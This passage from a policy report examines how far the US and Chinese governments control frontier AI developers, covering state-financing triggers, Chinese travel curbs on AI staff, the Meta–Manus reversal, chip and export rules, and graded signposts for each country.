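Running costs would be another problem. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of about $70 billion, more than a third of the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for all federal research and development. They propose saving money by training fewer and smaller models, but a laboratory that did so might not stay at the frontier. If free models really are nearly as good, it is unclear why taxpayers should buy the companies. The best answer is that a public laboratory could make models people trust more than those of foreign companies, which is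 an argument for public AI whether or not the private companies fail.

### Triggers for state financing

Financial distress usually appears in accounts and contracts before a rescue, so outsiders can watch for it. The thresholds below are this report's own.

| Trigger | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cover | Available money falls below the next 12 months' commitments | Anthropic has about 3.8 times as much, counting the share sale; OpenAI's figure is not public |
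| Failed fundraising | A leading developer abandons a funding round or listing, or accepts a much lower valuation | OpenAI's round is unfinished, but at a higher valuation than in March |
| Missed payments | A developer defaults on a large computing contract | None known |
| Official finding | The government certifies that a developer cannot raise private money on reasonable terms | None known |
| Public commitment | Congress or an agency promises a developer a loan, guarantee or rescue | None known |

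The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would require officials to certify that private funding had failed before the government used the Act's money to buy shares, and would keep the government's stake below 15%. Such an official finding would be a particularly clear sign that frontier AI capability is moving from companies to governments.

### State funding: level 1

State funding scores 1 because a president and a senator have proposed government shareholdings, but no government is known to have rescued a frontier developer or gained a say in one in exchange for funding. The Intel stake does not count because Intel makes chips. The small holdings that state-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought in leading American developers do not count either, because the funds invested alongside private shareholders in companies that had plenty of other offers.

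If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake in non-voting shares, the score would stay at 1, although Washington would gain a financial interest in the company's success. A veto attached to those shares would raise the score to 2, even if OpenAI didn't need the money. A federal loan guarantee would also raise it to 2 if it kept a developer in business and let officials decide what the developer trained next.

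## China's tightening control over its private AI companies

As in the US, China's leading models come from private companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). But Chinese officials already had much more power over such companies in 2024 than American officials had over theirs. A state investor has been able to appoint a director at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, while the US government owns no shares in a frontier developer. Since 2024, Chinese officials have extended their power to the companies' staff, owners, chips and exports.

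### Powers the state had by 2024

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a February 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. These rules give the state real power over releases, but officials designed them mainly to control what people read. Registration does not cover models that a company uses only for research.

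The Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the firm to support it. In a private firm, this organisation has no formal power over management, and outsiders can rarely tell how much attention the founder pays to it.

The Chinese state holds special shares in some private technology companies. Typically, a state fund buys about 1% of a subsidiary and gets a board seat in return. ByteDance sold such a stake in 2021, and an Alibaba subsidiary did so in 2023. Both businesses handle media content, so officials probably wanted to influence online content more than AI research.

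Regulators can also punish a company through data and security reviews. In 2021 they opened one into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, reportedly against their advice. They removed its apps from Chinese app stores and later fined it about 8 billion yuan. An AI founder would probably take even an informal hint from these regulators seriously.

### Travel limits on AI staff

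The first reports of travel limits at a leading AI company came in March 2025, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, staff who worked on models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the government had made the rule. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening investors before letting them meet its managers.

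By May 2026, Chinese agencies required important AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The agencies chose people based on the importance of their work as well as their seniority, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, but applying them to engineers at private companies was unusual.

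Two sets of published rules followed. From 1 July, rules on outbound investment restricted sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. From 15 September, rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, allowed exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn the rules' scope only when officials apply them.

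Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people to grow. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) describes the September rules as the legal basis for this extension. If so, the approvals that began in the spring predate the law that best supports them.

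Nearly all the reporting on the 2026 approvals relies on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and officials have not published the number of people on the list or the share of trips they refuse. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers sometimes present the limits as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. But the later reports are consistent with the published rules and with what happened to the founders of Manus.

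### Manus and foreign capital

Manus makes an AI agent that does jobs such as market research and coding. The company moved from China to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials intervened after the sale had closed, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026).

In January 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, opened a security review of Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus. Two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, could not leave China from March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission prohibited the purchase on 27 April in a one-line statement.

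Meta gave up Manus, although it had said the deal fully complied with the law. Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August and warned that some users might lose data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had planned to buy it back for $2 billion. Manus had also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September the founders were running the company again, but its future ownership was unsettled, as China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports.

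Chinese officials forced an American company, Meta, to give up Manus, which is based in Singapore. They were probably able to do this because they could keep Manus's founders in China and because Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese businesses. Manus was not known for training frontier models, so the order did little to keep frontier capability in China. But it means a foreign company is very unlikely to be able to buy DeepSeek or Moonshot.

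American officials can also undo a completed purchase on security grounds. In 2019 they made a Chinese company agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which it had owned for years, but they did not stop Grindr's managers from leaving the country.

The NDRC also said in April that it would examine foreign investment, particularly American investment, in Chinese AI companies much more closely, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. American rules have restricted some investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so both governments are now trying to keep American money out of the same companies. A Chinese developer that can't raise money abroad will depend more on domestic investors, many of which are state-owned.

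### Instructions on foreign chips

Chinese officials have also told companies which chips to buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had ordered large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new guidance required data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case.

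Officials were more flexible with chips the companies badly needed. In January 2026 they reportedly told customs agents to keep out Nvidia's more powerful H200, but later that month approved purchases by a few large companies. They seem to want to build up the domestic chip industry without stopping the best developers from training models.

DeepSeek's experience helps explain the exceptions. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the training failed repeatedly and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The company did not confirm this account. If it is right, following official advice delayed a leading laboratory's model by months, and officials then let the company change course.

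### Export controls on models

In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The talks also covered possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

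The rules that followed were milder. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries jointly announced a draft export list that adds 23 AI technologies (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It would ban exports of some and require licences for others. The commerce ministry also explained how the rules would treat models that contain restricted technology, as 谢 and 黄 report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

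| Way of taking a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through a website, app or other online service | Not an export |
| A small version runs on the customer's own device | Not an export |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
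| The developer installs it on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

China's draft export controls would completely ban some exports, including AI tools for generating malicious code. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt from the controls.

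The draft focuses on transfers of the technology itself and does not restrict customers' access. The US government did nearly the opposite in June, when it cut off foreigners who only used Anthropic's models online. Chinese officials have a commercial reason to preserve access, since Chinese companies are still trying to win foreign customers with low prices and open weights.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Companies must register before transferring listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or coming under a foreign owner's control, as Manus did. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber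 Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Registration has therefore not stopped open releases so far, but officials learn of each transfer in advance.

### The planned AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the country would speed up work on one and set safety and ethics standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden, officials plan transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under looser rules.

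The announcement should be treated with some caution, because the State Council put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and did not produce one. In July 2026, the NDRC had also promised to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The standards are more likely to arrive soon, since China had already drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

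Life-cycle standards would be a bigger change than another law on chatbots, because they could cover training as well as release. A duty to report vulnerabilities would give Chinese officials some of the information the NSA wants from American companies. It is not yet clear whether an agency could stop a training run that broke the standards.

### State computing and procurement

The Chinese state can provide a lot of AI computing through companies it owns. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest more in AI computing. Since 2022, the government has also been building a national computing network with eight regional hubs. The network is meant to move work from crowded coastal cities to western provinces with cheap power.

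The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, would connect these resources more closely. It provides for government purchases of computing services, computer leasing, model evaluation, and a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct work to it. This system could eventually let officials reserve capacity in a crisis. It would be less useful for training a frontier model, which needs many thousands of similar chips close together.

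In early 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80% of China's newly built AI computing capacity was idle, partly because local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres that developers did not want. One of the better state-owned sites, China Mobile's in Hohhot, opened in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips. Its stated performance equals that of about 7,000 H100s, which is less than that of Lux, the first Genesis machine.

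State-owned companies have trained large models too. In 2024 China Telecom released TeleChat2, a 115-billion-parameter model that it had trained on Huawei chips. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six:

6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

That is close to the figure for Switzerland's Apertus and well below the frontier. But a state-owned company chose the project, paid for it and kept a copy of the weights. If China wanted a government-directed training run at frontier scale, it would have some experience to build on.

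The state is also an investor and customer. According to an October Caixin headline, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (just over $8 billion) had invested in a first group of projects. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest about as much as the whole fund every four days in 2026. Local governments also give developers vouchers for computing time and offer cheap electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. This support can influence a company's choices without giving officials a say in its management.

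### Nationalized in all but name?

Some American analysts think China's AI companies are already effectively nationalized. They can cite the special shares, the exit approvals, the Manus order and the instructions on chips. A founder who can't sell the company abroad, choose its chips freely or travel overseas without permission, even for a family holiday, has lost much of what private ownership usually provides.

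There is little public evidence that Chinese officials choose what the laboratories train, appoint their managers or divide resources between them, as they would if they ran the companies. The companies compete fiercely for customers and staff, and often publish models that help their rivals. They also seem to do things their regulators would not approve of. InternetUA relays a September report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's most important AI companies, on suspicion of sending Chinese users' questions to Claude, a model made by their American competitor Anthropic.

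The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay offers a different reading, which it calls "state steering". It argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence the companies that it has little need to seize them. Seizure would also be risky, because frontier development depends on talented engineers, quick decisions and commercial rewards. A nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. As evidence that officials understand this, the essay cites a 2025 law that promises support for private business, and policy documents on better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes.

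This reading fits the mild export draft, the exceptions for Nvidia chips and DeepSeek's return to using those chips. It fits the travel limits less well, because they do some of the harm that the essay expects Beijing to avoid. An ambitious young researcher may decide to leave China before becoming important enough to be restricted. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders too. Officials evidently accept some damage to the industry to keep people and technology in the country, but they have not been willing to risk a state takeover.

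#### Five conditions for harder measures

The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider going further. The assessments in the right-hand column are this report's own.

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One company or model becomes indispensable and resists state guidance | Not met; several companies compete, and none is known to have openly resisted |
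| A model causes a major safety or political incident | None known on this scale |
| War or an acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan or sanctions | Not met, though American chip controls continue |
| American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with different aims | Partly met; Mythos worried Beijing, but Chinese firms are trying to match it |
| The state loses control of computing, for instance through offshore clusters or foreign ownership | Partly met in the case of Manus, which officials reversed |

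Even then, the essay predicts that tighter licensing, closer party involvement, compulsory government access and limits on overseas use would come before any formal seizure. Milder versions of some of these steps arrived within five months, although none of the conditions had clearly been met. The export draft also offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, which suggests that officials are not very worried about such centres.

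The argument that the Chinese government is steering private AI companies rather than taking them over is hard to disprove, because almost any measure short of seizure is consistent with it. It would look wrong if officials replaced a laboratory's chief executive, moved its researchers into a state institute or ordered it to train a particular model. If a leading developer openly refused an official request and suffered no penalty, the argument that the government is taking over would look weaker.

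#### The companies' military role

There is some evidence against the essay's further claim that Chinese AI laboratories, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, are not known to have been deeply involved in their country's military-industrial complex. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, which the company disputed. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Reuters later found military tenders and patents that mentioned DeepSeek, and a state-owned arms maker has advertised a military vehicle that uses its model.

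Most of this evidence shows that the armed forces use Chinese models, but it is weaker evidence of the companies' involvement. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a military contractor can build on them without the company's help or knowledge. The American accusations may rest on better intelligence, but officials published little of it. The draft ban on exporting AI agents that serve national defence suggests that such agents exist or soon will, but not who makes them.

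The claim may be right about deep involvement, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because China's armed forces are much more secretive than the Pentagon. A Chinese company also could not publicly sue them over the terms of a contract, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

### Where Chinese and American practice overlap

The Chinese and American governments now both review important AI models before public release. China's review is compulsory and its rules are public, but its tests mostly concern speech. The American review tests for hacking and is formally voluntary, with secret rules. If China's life-cycle standards include dangerous capabilities, the two systems will become more alike.

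Chinese and American officials also have discretion to act case by case. China's registration notice covers several kinds of transfer, plus any others that the ministry names in a notice to exporters. The Commerce Department's "is informed" letters work in much the same way. Informal requests also matter in both countries. DeepSeek's staff handed in their passports under a rule of uncertain origin, and American companies reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request.

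China is mainly trying to stop its own researchers from leaving, while the United States is restricting foreigners' access to its models and research. The June order denied foreigners access to two American models, and the NSA's proposed clearances would keep most foreigners out of sensitive research. American companies can also challenge their government in court and sometimes win, as Anthropic did in California, but no leading Chinese developer is known to have tried this in China.

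### Grades for China

The table uses the same 0-to-4 scale as for the United States. The grades are less certain, because China publishes less about its dealings with companies.

| Signpost | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government-directed training run | 1 | State-owned companies have trained large models, but none known at the frontier |
| Compute requisition | 1 | The Five-Year Plan provides for national dispatch of computing, but no large seizure of private capacity is known |
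| Security clearance requirements | 0 | Officials decide who may travel, but no general clearance rule for working on models is known |
| State-controlled data centre | 1 | State-owned sites exist, but none is known to be large enough for frontier work |
| State funding with a say | 2 | A state investor has a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary |
| Control over weights and release | 3 | Public services need registration, and exports of listed technology now do too |

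The funding grade is the most debatable. The state paid only a token sum for its ByteDance stake, so it bought influence without financing the company's AI work. I still grade it a 2, because a veto attached to donated OpenAI shares would also get a 2.

The chip instructions do not raise the grade for requisition, because they limited what companies could buy and gave the state no computing power. The grade would rise to 2 if officials used the national network to take a large block of a company's chips for a state project.

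The six signposts do not cover control over where researchers may go, which is one of the biggest changes, just as they do not cover the NSA's pause on research. If they included this control, China would be at level 3, because the approvals have become a regular practice and published rules now support exit bans.
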